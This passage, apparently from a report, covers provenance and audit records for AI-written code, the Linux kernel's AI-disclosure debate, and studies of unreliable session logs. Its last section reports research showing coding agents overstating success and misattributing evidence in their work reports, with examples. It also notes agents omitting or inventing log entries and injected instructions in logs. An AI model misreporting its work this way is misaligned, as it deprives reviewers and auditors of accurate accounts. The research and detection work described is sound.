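*Agent Trace* (2026), from the company behind the Cursor editor, proposes a common format for these records. Each record must contain the format's version, a unique ID, the time and a list of files. It can also include the commit, the tool and its version, and extra data from the vendor. For each file, the record lists the conversations that contributed and the ranges of lines that came from each one. Records can link to each conversation and to related material such as the prompt.

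The format has four types of contributor:

- Human: a developer wrote the code directly.
- AI: a model generated it.
- Mixed: a person edited AI output, or an AI edited a person's code.
- Unknown: nobody can determine the origin.

For an AI contributor, the record can give the exact model. A range can also have a different contributor from the rest of its conversation, for instance because one agent handed the work to another. In words, the main part of a record for the payment service might be:

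- Commit: the one that added request keys
- Tool: Claude Code, with its version number
- File: the code that handles payments
- Conversation: a link to the engineer's session
- Lines 40 to 85: AI, with the name of the model
- Lines 86 to 90: mixed

To trace the 48-hour setting, the maintainer would use blame to find the commit that last changed the line. She would then open that commit's record and look for the range that contains the line. Line numbers shift as a file changes, so the record uses the numbers from that commit. It can also include a hash, a short code calculated from the text of the range, which lets a tool recognise the lines if someone moves them.

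The record would then give her a link to the session, where she could read the engineer's remark about the mobile app. But Agent Trace doesn't store the session, so if Claude Code has deleted the log, she learns only that an AI wrote the line. Agent Trace also has no standard field for the person who started the session, so that name has to come from the commit or the vendor's extra data.

By design, Cursor's Agent Trace doesn't track who legally owns the code or which training data influenced it, assess the code's quality, or require a particular interface. It also doesn't specify where a team should keep the records.

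Agent Trace is still a draft, published in January 2026 as version 0.1.0 with a request for comments. Its formal rules accept only two-part version numbers, such as 1.0, so a strict checker would reject the draft's own examples, which use 0.1.0. The shortest valid record attributes lines 1 to 50 of a file to an AI without identifying the model, conversation or commit, so two tools could both follow the format and leave records of very different value.

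Another unsolved problem is that records can lose track of the commits they describe. Developers often rewrite a project's history before merging, for example by moving their commits on top of a colleague's newer work. Git then gives the commits new IDs, but the records still refer to the old ones. Cursor expects different tools to handle this differently and says the results may influence the specification.

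In April 2026, Thoughtworks recommended that teams using coding agents assess tools that use the format. It saw early signs of adoption in the agents Cline and OpenCode and the tool Git AI. That is little adoption for a standard, which becomes useful only when all of a project's agents write the same kind of record.

### Entire's Checkpoints

The company Entire goes further and keeps the session itself. Its Checkpoints tool stores the prompts, responses and tool calls behind each commit in the project's repository. Danjou, in *How Entire Works Under the Hood*, describes the steps, based on Claude Code's explanation of the tool's source code:

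1. Small programs called hooks run at set points in the agent's session and in Git.
2. Whenever the agent finishes a turn, the tool saves a snapshot of the files on a temporary branch, a separate line of history that stays on the developer's computer.
3. When someone commits, the tool adds a line with a random 12-character checkpoint ID to the commit message.
4. The tool copies the session data to a permanent branch, files it under the same ID and deletes the temporary branch.

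By default, Entire uploads the permanent branch along with the code. Colleagues who read the ordinary project history see only the extra line in each commit message. They can follow its ID to the session, or start from the session and find the commit. Entire also has an experimental command, `entire why`, that takes a file and line number and returns the prompt and session that produced the line. If the shop had used it, the maintainer could have gone from the 48-hour setting to the engineer's remark in one step.

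However, the link can break when teams merge a pull request, because they often squash its commits into one. Danjou warns that the checkpoint lines then disappear. The session data still exists, but nothing in the merged commit points to it. The tool doesn't store the pull request's number either, so a maintainer can't easily use that to find the session.

Whether a session gets recorded also depends on the agent. Entire supports Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and several others, but not Copilot in VS Code or on GitHub's website. If the tool misses a session, a team can attach it later, provided someone notices and still has the log. Storing whole conversations beside the code creates a privacy problem, since everyone who can read the repository can usually read them.

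Entire calculates how much of each commit the agent wrote. Just before the agent starts on a new prompt, the tool compares the files with its last snapshot to find what the person has changed since the agent's previous turn. In Danjou's example, the agent wrote 150 lines and the person added 25:

150 / (150 + 25) = 85.7%

The person also modified 10 of the agent's lines, but these don't affect the percentage. If they are among the 150 and we count them as human, the agent's share falls to 140 out of 175, or 80%.

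Deletions also require an assumption. If a person adds lines to a file and later deletes some, the tool subtracts the deletions from that person's own lines first. Suppose the person in the example adds the 25 lines and then deletes 10 of the agent's. The file now has 140 lines from the agent and 25 from the person, so the agent's share is 84.8%. The tool would instead count 150 lines for the agent and 15 for the person, which gives the agent 90.9%.

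Even an exact percentage of AI-written lines would reveal little about who shaped the software. The agent may have written every line of the payment fix, but the engineer supplied the fact that determined how long to keep the keys. The percentage leaves out the rejected lock because none of its lines remain. It also weighs all lines equally, though a person's 25 lines might be a crucial safety check or a list of country names. A maintainer would much rather know whether anyone read the agent's lines, which the percentage doesn't show.

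### The Linux kernel's label

Linux kernel developers, who work on the core of the Linux operating system, chose to record AI use with a label in the commit message. Contributors email changes, called patches, to the people in charge of the relevant part of the kernel, who decide whether to accept them. Each patch must include a "Signed-off-by" line from the contributor, certifying the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code.

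Levin drafted *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, after kernel maintainers reached a consensus on AI at their 2025 summit. It bars agents from signing off patches, because only humans can legally certify the origin of code. The person who submits a patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that its licence is compatible, sign off and take full responsibility. Other projects are stricter. Gentoo banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 and NetBSD requires written approval for them, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel*.

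The kernel's guidance also asked contributors to add a label that named the agent and model. The documentation gave this example, which ends with the names of two programs that analyse code:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

On 1 July 2026, Brauner complained in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) that the labels had turned the project's history into free advertising for AI companies, and asked what anyone would do with the information. Corbet, a long-time kernel developer who runs the documentation, replied the same day (2026) that he remembered two reasons for the labels. They would let the project find the affected commits if a court ruled against a particular model on copyright, or if a model turned out to be prone to certain security flaws. Corbet wouldn't guess whether the labels would ever be useful for either purpose.

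Corbet also counted the labels, which appeared on 706 commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. He thought the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Brauner favoured dropping it but suggested, as a compromise, shortening the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model. Another developer, Theodore Ts'o, objected to naming the model because some developers use unreleased products whose names aren't public (quoted in Carvalho Chehab, 2026).

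The next day, Jeff Layton proposed removing the requirement. He argued that many people ignored it, that it advertised AI companies, and that nobody had made clear what the information was for. In an exchange quoted in Layton's reply (2026), Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, disagreed and wanted the project to get people to follow the rule. He didn't care which model people used, only that they disclosed using one. Others on the kernel mailing list used the information to decide how to review a patch and how much priority to give it. Layton suggested putting the information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches.

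Hildenbrand (2026) found the label of little help in daily work, because he couldn't tell from it how a contributor had used a model, or whether they had used one at all when it was missing. Brauner quotes a developer who jokingly proposed adding a comment to the label, such as "translate commit message" or "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Such a comment would be useful because a maintainer would treat those two patches very differently.

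Corbet took up the shorter label on 22 July in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026). He was nervous about setting policy without a consensus, and asked whether the change would satisfy at least one maintainer who was stripping the labels from patches before applying them. In the same discussion, Konstantin Ryabitsev showed that an agent can easily learn to record how the model was used, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". He didn't ask to make this part of the rule, and the short form went into the documentation without it. Maintainers could no longer use the label to find code from a particular model, so the project gave up both uses that Corbet remembered.

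A less disputed part of the guidance may be more useful to reviewers. An AI assistant fixing a bug should reproduce it, write a fix, build it, and check that it works, and must then "indicate what could not be done". If it couldn't reproduce the bug, or build or test the fix, it has to say so, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. Under the same rule, the agent working on the payment service would have had to tell the reviewer that the card company was simulated.

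### Dropping the label

Maintainers decided to remove the short label after only a few months, at their summit in Prague on 8 October, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports the reasons. About 10% of the 18,533 commits in test versions of Linux 7.3 had the label, although developers believed that far more involved AI. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others deliberately ignored it, so maintainers could infer almost nothing from a missing label. Kroah-Hartman now supported the removal too, but the patch had not been merged by 16 October.

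Maintainers still want to know how contributors make their patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report from the summit saying that this information should go in the cover letter and need not be in the permanent change description. That suits a reviewer, who reads the emailed cover letter before accepting the patch. It is less convenient for someone investigating a fault years later, because `git blame` leads to the commit and they have to look for the email separately.

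LPAR objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI-generated code caused them. The post also argues that unlabelled AI code could weaken the kernel's copyright licence. But so many labels were missing that an investigator couldn't have compared AI-assisted code with the rest, which makes the objection about defects less convincing.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads it, dismissed rules against using AI for particular tasks and said he expects developers to "understand what they are doing". That week he posted patches he had written with Claude Code. According to Slashdot, he explained that the agent wrote the code, the tests and the first documentation and reviewed the code under his direction, while he ran the benchmarks himself. A reviewer learns much more from that explanation than from the label "Assisted-by: LLM". Reviewers then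 found a race condition in the patches, a fault that depends on the exact timing of events.

### Inferring the agent from its style

If contributors don't label their work, a program might be able to recognise the agent. Ghaleb trained such a program, AgenTag, on 33,580 pull requests from five agents. He removed the agents' names, standard templates and signature lines from the text so that the program couldn't simply rely on labels. The table gives its F1 score for identifying each agent from the pull request description and commit messages alone.

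| Agent | Pull requests | Markers removed | Markers left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,793 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,967 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Devin | 4,822 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Claude Code | 458 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

Without the markers, the average weighted by the number of pull requests was 0.95. It mostly reflects Codex, which supplied nearly two-thirds of the data and is easy to recognise because it writes little. Its commit messages had a median length of 35 characters, compared with 231 for Claude Code. Copilot began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan".

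The code itself hardly helped. In a sample with more equal numbers from each agent, the program scored 0.89 using the text and 0.59 using the code. Adding the code to the other information about a pull request made no improvement. AgenTag therefore identifies whoever described the change, who may not have written it. It could label Claude Code's work as human if a developer wrote the description, or label a developer's own code as an agent's if an agent described it.

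Ghaleb also tested whether the program could tell agents from people, and it scored 0.89. This result is less certain because some of the pull requests labelled human came partly from agents. Agents' habits also change. When Ghaleb trained the program on earlier pull requests and tested it on later ones, all from a period of about seven months, its score fell to 0.71 for Devin and 0.65 for Cursor. The data end in July 2025, so the program would need newer examples before anyone relied on it now.

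This may be good enough for estimating how much agents contribute across thousands of projects, but it is poor evidence against a particular contributor, who may just write like Copilot. It also gives a maintainer no session to look up. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of single commits in which an agent left no signature.

### Is the responsible person enough?

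There are good reasons to follow Torvalds' position when deciding whether to accept a change. A person who has signed off can answer questions and fix problems, and a fault in a payment service affects users the same way whoever wrote it. A rule about responsibility also avoids having to decide how much AI help requires a label.

But it relies on the person understanding the code, and a signature doesn't prove that they do. Kernel contributors have to defend their patches to experts before anyone merges them, whereas most agent-written pull requests on GitHub get no review. The shop's engineer was responsible for the payment fix but had forgotten the session behind it. The maintainer needed a provenance record that led her to that session, because she couldn't find it from his name or the model's name.

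Knowing the exact model matters more when a fault may be widespread. Suppose security researchers discover that one model often writes code that doesn't check whether a user is allowed to see a file. A company whose agents all write Agent Trace records could search for that model's code and review it first. It would still have to review the rest eventually, because people and other models make the same mistake.

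A search for AI-written code can find only the changes that were recorded. A company can get complete records more easily than Linux can, because it can choose which agents its staff use and have the tools write the records automatically. The kernel takes patches from thousands of people with their own tools and had to rely on each of them to add a line by hand.

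## What makes a session log good enough for an audit?

Saving every session may not be enough to settle a dispute. Suppose the shop's bank asks whether anyone tested the request keys against the real card company, and the engineer produces a log in which the payment tests pass. The bank's auditor still has to find out whether the log is complete and unedited, and whether it matches the code the shop released.

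She needs a log with six properties:

| Property | What it means | How a log can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every relevant instruction, command, result and edit is there | The log has the test run that passed but not the two that failed |
| Accuracy about what ran | The log has the exact command, its real output and the setting it ran in | "Payment tests passed" appears without the fact that the card company was simulated |
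| Evidence of alteration | A reader can tell if anyone has changed the log | After the first complaint, someone adds a line in which the engineer approves the 48 hours |
| Independence | Someone other than the party under audit makes or holds the record | The engineer under investigation has the only copy |
| Link to the delivered code | The log identifies the exact version that came out of the session | The log is genuine, but a colleague rewrote the code before release |
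| Retention | The log lasts as long as people may have questions | The tool deletes the log after 30 days and the double charges begin a year later |

Cryptography can show that someone has altered a log, and it helps with the log's independence and with linking the log to the code, but it can't make the log complete or accurate.

### Hashes, signatures and registers

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If the auditor has the log's original hash, she can calculate the hash again and compare the two to see whether the log has changed.

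A tool can also chain the entries in a log by putting each entry's hash into the next one. If someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate the later hashes, or delete the last ten entries, and the chain will look intact. The auditor can detect this only if somebody else already holds the latest hash.

A digital signature shows who vouched for a log. The signer has a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key that anyone may have. The signer's software uses the private key to calculate a signature from the log's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The check fails if someone has edited the log since it was signed or used a different key to sign it. But the signer can write a new version of the log, put an old date on it and sign that.

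A public append-only register makes such backdating much harder. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a standard for these registers in June 2026. IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* describes the process, which would work like this for a session log:

1. The company signs a statement that contains the log or just its hash.
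2. The register's operator checks the signature and any other conditions the register has published.
3. The operator adds the statement to the register, where nobody can later change, delete or reorder it unnoticed.
4. The operator issues a receipt, which an auditor can check without contacting the operator.

The last draft of the standard, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2025), compares this to having a document notarised.

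The receipt can be short because the register hashes each pair of entries together, then each pair of results, until one hash represents the whole register. To prove that one entry out of eight is included, a receipt needs three other hashes: one for the neighbouring entry, one for the neighbouring pair and one for the other half of the register. With a million entries, it needs about 20.

A dishonest operator could show different people different versions of the register. *Agent Record* (2026), an individual contributor's IETF draft, therefore has independent witnesses check each new overall hash, sign it as well, and publish their signatures elsewhere.

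If the shop had registered the hash of its log on the day of the session, nobody could have added an approval a year later without the auditor noticing. She would still need the log, because she can't recover it from the hash.

### A proposed format for session logs

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a common format for logs from different companies' agents, and a way to sign them. Each record must identify the session, the model and the model's provider. It then lists what happened, in order, using five types of entry:

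- messages from the user or the agent
- tool calls, with their inputs
- tool results
- reasoning, if the provider makes it available
- system events, such as a change in the agent's permissions

A record can also include the time of each entry, the commit, the program that recorded the session, and the lines of code that came from the session. The record of those lines resembles Agent Trace, and Birkholz and colleagues have not yet validated that part on real sessions.

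The recording program puts the record in a signed envelope when the session ends or at set checkpoints. A summary on the outside of the envelope lists the session's ID, vendor and start time, so people can sort records without opening them. The signature doesn't cover this summary, so an auditor should rely on the record inside.

The format is looser than an auditor would want. Times and commits are optional, and even an empty list of entries is valid. Like Agent Trace, the format classifies contributors by type but has no standard field for a person's name. Unless a tool's vendor adds that information, the auditor may be unable to find out who approved the payment fix, even if the tool follows the format.

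Birkholz and colleagues compare their format with eleven laws and standards, including the EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act and the payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS. They identify common requirements such as automatic logging, timestamps and protection against alteration. Some of the comparisons overstate what the laws require. For recording inputs and identifying people, they cite parts of the AI Act that, as they note elsewhere in the draft, apply only to biometric identification, such as face matching. They also quote the Cyber Resilience Act as requiring "tamper-proof" lists of software components, but the Act asks for a list in a common, machine-readable format. Their recommendation to keep records for at least 12 months would not satisfy the rules they cite for US federal cloud services, which require another 18 months in cold storage.

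### Drafts and rivals

This format is an Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone replaces it. The IETF considers it inappropriate to cite one except as "work in progress". In slides for an IETF meeting, Birkholz and colleagues were still looking for a working group to take on their proposal. A second version, dated 31 August 2026, has the same basic structure and security and privacy warnings.

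It has many competitors. In late November, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the document list of the working group behind the register standard, listed 39 related documents, none of which the group had adopted. Fifteen had agents in their titles, including one whose author had already abandoned the idea.

Some of the rivals address weaknesses in the basic format. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes numbering the records and having an independent custodian hold them, so that a gap in the numbers would show that one was missing. But this draft covers only "material" actions, such as payments, contracts and changes that are hard to undo, so it might exclude most of a coding session. Another draft on the IETF's website, on "Agent Action Capsules", records actions that a safeguard blocked and separates attempted actions from observed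 results, which would help an auditor distinguish a test that the agent started from one that finished.

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packs a chained log, its signature and a program for checking them into one file. This is convenient, but an auditor should use her own copy of the program, because anyone who could forge the log could also replace the bundled one.

*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) uses an outside register to reveal whether someone has cut off the end of a log. The June version describes its receipts as records of "what an autonomous agent did". The August version changes this to what the agent "was recorded as doing", which is more accurate.

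### What a valid signature doesn't prove

According to the draft by Birkholz and colleagues, a signature shows who produced a record but not whether its contents are true, and nobody can detect changes made before signing. An agent that controls its own recording can leave out or invent entries. The draft therefore doesn't support the claim in their slides of "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". Later slides, IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, correctly state that a signature proves who signed the record, not "the truth of the contents".

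A register doesn't solve this either. According to the IETF standard, registration proves only who made a statement, and companies can register some statements and withhold others. If the payment tests failed in two sessions and passed in a third, the shop could register only the third. The auditor would then have a genuine, unaltered, but misleading log.

Numbering the records helps auditors notice if someone deletes one later, but not if the recorder never captured the event. A recorder that sits between the agent and its tools is harder for the agent to bypass. But if the agent runs a script that starts twenty other programs, the recorder may capture only the command that launched the script.

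A signature proves that the agent's stated reason for a choice was in the record when someone signed it, but not that it was the real reason. Some providers encrypt the reasoning, so an auditor can't read it without the provider's help.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, argue that an agent's own records can be useful but can't by themselves give an outsider proof that nobody can later dispute. They propose that several parties keep records, linked by a shared ID. The user's system would record requests and approvals, the agent its actions, and each outside service the requests it received. The computer running the agent could add remote attestation, which is evidence of what software was running and how it was configured.

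This would help with the bank's question. The test computer's network log would show whether the tests contacted the simulator or the real card company, and the card company could check whether it had received any test payments that day. These records could be enough even if the agent's log were unsigned. But the scheme needs the outside services to cooperate, and it reveals little about steps that happened entirely inside the agent's session.

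### From the source code to the running program

A session log usually ends at a commit, but customers use a program that a build service makes from the source code. Someone could tamper with the program during the build, or release it from the wrong version of the source. OSERA, a standards project in the finance industry, notes that its checks on source history and release information don't yet prove that a particular program came from a particular version of the source.

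Build provenance is a signed record of how software was built. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework sets levels of protection for builds and specifies what the record should contain, and in-toto provides a common format for the signed statement. The record normally includes the hash of the finished file, the source it came from, the build instructions and the service that ran them. One small project's decision record, *SLSA Build Provenance attestations on GitHub Release assets*, describes an automatic job that creates such a statement for every file in a release and publishes it with the files.

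The auditor can start from the program on the shop's server. She calculates its hash and finds the matching build record, which identifies the commit. If the commit has a link to the session, she can open the log. That link is the fragile part, because tools such as Checkpoints can lose it when a team combines commits.

She can't learn from build provenance why the keys last 48 hours or whether anyone tested them properly. A careful engineer and an unsupervised agent could submit the same code and get equally valid build records. A team therefore needs both build records and session logs, especially as SLSA and in-toto are much more mature than any format for agent sessions.

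### Which rules require records?

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and under Article 19 its provider must keep the logs for at least six months. These logs cover the system in use, for example a program that ranks job applicants, not the sessions in which an agent wrote that program. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include software development, so a coding agent isn't high-risk just because it writes code.

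The Act's documentation rules are more relevant. They require the provider of a high-risk system to keep technical documentation for ten years. Under Annex IV, the documentation must explain how the provider developed the system, give the main design choices with their reasons and assumptions, and include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The provider still has to explain a design choice if an agent made it.

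Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Neither date affects the shop's payment service because, although an AI wrote it, the service itself contains no AI.

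The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices on the EU market, regardless of who or what wrote the code. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. From 11 December 2027, they will also need technical documentation on the product's design, development, security risks and tests, and must keep it for at least ten years. The Act usually doesn't cover an online service on its own. But the shop's mobile app could count as a product, and the payment service could count as part of that product because the app can't take payments without the service. The shop would then have to document the service, though the Act doesn't require session logs.

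PCI DSS, which businesses accept through their contracts with banks and card companies, is closer to the shop's daily work. According to Birkholz and colleagues, it requires businesses to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the last three months immediately available. These logs mainly show who used the payment systems and card data. The council behind the standard also recommends that companies using AI in payment environments log the prompts and reasoning where possible, but doesn't require it. This guidance doesn't clearly cover sessions in which an agent edits the code.

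Aviation has the strictest requirements for linking code to the reasons behind it. Aviation regulators accept the standard *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (RTCA, 2011), known as DO-178C, as a way to show that aircraft software meets their rules. It has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would have no effect on safety. For levels A to C, the developer must be able to trace system requirements to detailed software requirements and then to the source code, and back again. The developer must also be able to trace the tests to the requirements.

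These duties already apply if an agent writes such code. People have to qualify the agent itself as a trusted tool only if they want to rely on it instead of fully verifying its output. Qualifying it would be very hard, because it may produce different output for the same request each time.

DO-178C also covers details like the 48-hour setting. When developers add a requirement that doesn't follow directly from a higher one, they must record the reason for it and pass the requirement to the people assessing safety. Under this rule, an unexplained 48-hour setting would fail review before release. DO-178C is expensive to follow, and few online shops would pay to apply it to their whole codebase, but a team could apply this one rule to its riskiest settings.

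### Secrets, storage and surveillance

A complete log contains much that nobody should keep, such as passwords. A tool's output may also include customers' names and payments, and an agent's reasoning may include guesses about someone's health or politics. Birkholz and colleagues recommend automatic rules to remove sensitive text and an option to record only some types of entry, though each removal makes the log a little less complete.

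Sensitive text has to be removed before signing, or the signature will no longer match. Emirdag's solution is a "redaction receipt", which replaces the text with its hash. In a dispute, whoever has the original can produce it, and the auditor can check that it matches the hash. This works badly for short secrets, because someone who finds the hash of a four-digit PIN can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long, secret random value before hashing prevents this.

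Privacy law may require a company to delete personal data that it must keep under another rule. Birkholz and colleagues suggest storing personal data separately from the rest of the log and deleting it once the required period ends. A company can also limit what it puts in a public register to hashes, since it can't remove entries later. If records must last ten years, the company also has to plan for signatures that no longer verify because the signer's certificate has expired.

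Text is cheap to store. If a company runs 1,000 sessions a day and each log takes up 5 megabytes, a year's logs total about 1.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Removing secrets, controlling access and finding the right session cost far more. An auditor may want an AI to search the logs, but a log can contain malicious instructions that the agent came across during its work. Birkholz and colleagues warn that these could take effect when another AI reads the log.

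Session logs also record what the developer does. A manager could see when someone started work, how often they asked for help and what they didn't understand. According to Birkholz and colleagues, even a summary left outside an encrypted record can reveal patterns of behaviour. Developers who expect their manager to read everything may take their awkward questions to a tool that doesn't keep logs, much as some designers left out reasons that others could use against them. The official log would then lack the conversations an auditor most needs.

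A company that has a model rate its developers from their session logs may have to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules for that model, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers. It is better for someone outside the developer's management to hold the logs and open them only for a specific incident. Birkholz and colleagues also propose recording who opened a log, when, and on what legal basis, although that record contains personal data too.

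## How often do agents misreport their own work?

Someone with a complete session log can check an agent's claims about its work, but most people read only the work report. In a sample of 435 reports from real coding sessions, 37% contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradict or don't support. The term covers both honest mistakes and deception, because a reviewer can tell from a log that a claim is wrong but rarely why the agent made it.

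### What developers notice

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A language model identified 16,118 of these episodes, and people who checked a sample confirmed 93% of them. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes, usually by announcing success too early. Only ignoring instructions (38.33%) and misunderstanding requests (26.95%) were more common.

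These are shares of complaints, so they leave out false reports that developers believed. Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but developers objected less often overall, so misreporting may not have become more frequent. When Tang and colleagues analysed code editors and command-line tools separately, the growth in each was too small to distinguish from chance.

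### A count of work reports

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used one collection of reports to identify the kinds of false claims agents make and another to measure how common those claims are.

For the first, they started from 1,221 passages that Tang's team had labelled as misreporting. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. The admission is good evidence that something was wrong, and the challenge identifies the disputed claim. This left 395 claims, and they could establish from the records exactly what was wrong with 339 of them.

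Every one of these cases contains an error, so they can't show how common errors are. To measure that, the researchers drew 500 other sessions at random from SWE-chat, the collection of published logs, and took one report from each session that had a suitable one. One researcher compared the claims in these 435 reports with the conversation and log up to when each was written, and a second checked the results. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond them, but not merely because a test was missing.

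By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

The 37% figure gives a miscounted list the same weight as a false statement that a repair is live, so it doesn't mean a third of the reports were useless. It may also be too low, because the researchers didn't count a claim as unfaithful if they couldn't tell whether it was true.

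The sample comes from developers who worked on public projects and chose to publish their logs, and results may differ for company code. It also mostly covers one family of models. Claude models produced 94.9% of the annotated responses in the part of SWE-chat that Tang and colleagues used, which dates from January to April 2026. Yang and colleagues don't break their result down by model, so it is weak evidence about agents from OpenAI or Google, or about Claude models released since.

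### Real work and false conclusions

The admitted errors fall into four categories. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because a few claims belong to two.

| Category | Share of 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported that all changes to a form were in place, but some of the page's controls still had the old text boxes |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had 10 |
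| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without any test that isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a repaired version as healthy, but the health check was of the previous version |

Agents seldom claimed work they hadn't done. In one session, an agent had to update a pull request that conflicted with newer code. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The user noticed that the pull request still showed the conflicts. The pull request came from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository, and the agent had uploaded its work to the main repository under a similar name.

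The agent first tried uploading to the name it expected, and nothing changed. It then found the fork and uploaded the work there, and a final check showed that the pull request was ready to merge. The 225 tests had really passed, but they tested the code and couldn't show where the agent had put it. The test results would have given a reviewer more reason to believe the report, although its main claim was false.

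Other overstatements concern situations that the code doesn't handle. One agent raised the maximum number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page still asked for 100 at a time, so the new maximum had no effect. Someone who looked only at the edited line would have found the change that the report described.

### The cost of a correction

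After a user challenged one of these claims, resolving it took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the time users spent reading, thinking and testing between messages. They include finishing work that the agent should already have done, so not all of that time was due to the false report.

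Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Excluding the first objections, the figure was still 31%. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably with the broken software rather than the report. None of these figures cover false claims that nobody noticed, which may be the more harmful ones. If the payment service's work report had falsely listed a successful test with the real card company, the shop might have discovered the error only when customers complained.

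### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check a report against the log. It works through these steps:

1. It reads the complete report and the part of the session that came before it.
2. It picks out the statements that the records could confirm or contradict.
3. It compares each statement with the records, looking for the kinds of error in the table above.
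4. It labels the statement faithful or unfaithful, and gives the relevant evidence and its reasons.

The researchers showed FaithDetector nothing that happened after the report, so it couldn't rely on a user's complaint. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

The comparison covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The published percentages imply that 484 of these claims, about one in five, were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught 421 of them and raised 42 false alarms, while the baseline caught 289 and raised 78. FaithDetector's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline.

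One agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the reader moves down the page. FaithDetector detected that the reader had to press a "Load more" button, but the baseline missed this. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

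All the test reports came from SWE-chat, so nobody knows how well FaithDetector works on a company's private projects. Its instructions were also more detailed than the baseline's, so the test can't show whether the list of error types or some other part of the instructions made the difference. Its accuracy is also limited by the quality of the log.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

For a reviewer on GitHub, the pull request description often takes the place of the work report. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code changes in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. This is the analysis that Estes and colleagues cite in their work on code review. A program gave each description a score from 0 to 1:

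score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the size of the change. The file-type part checks whether the change includes the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. The task-type part checks whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. Suppose the payment agent's description mentions new tests but the change contains no test files. With 0.9 for scope, 0 for file types and 1 for task type, the overall score is 0.57. The researchers treated any score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch.

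The study found 406 serious mismatches between descriptions and actual changes, affecting 1.7% of the pull requests. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor and below 1% for Claude Code, Codex and Devin. The researchers then manually sorted 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong into eight types. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that weren't there, 22.0% left out important changes, and 18.8% were unfinished or consisted of standard text.

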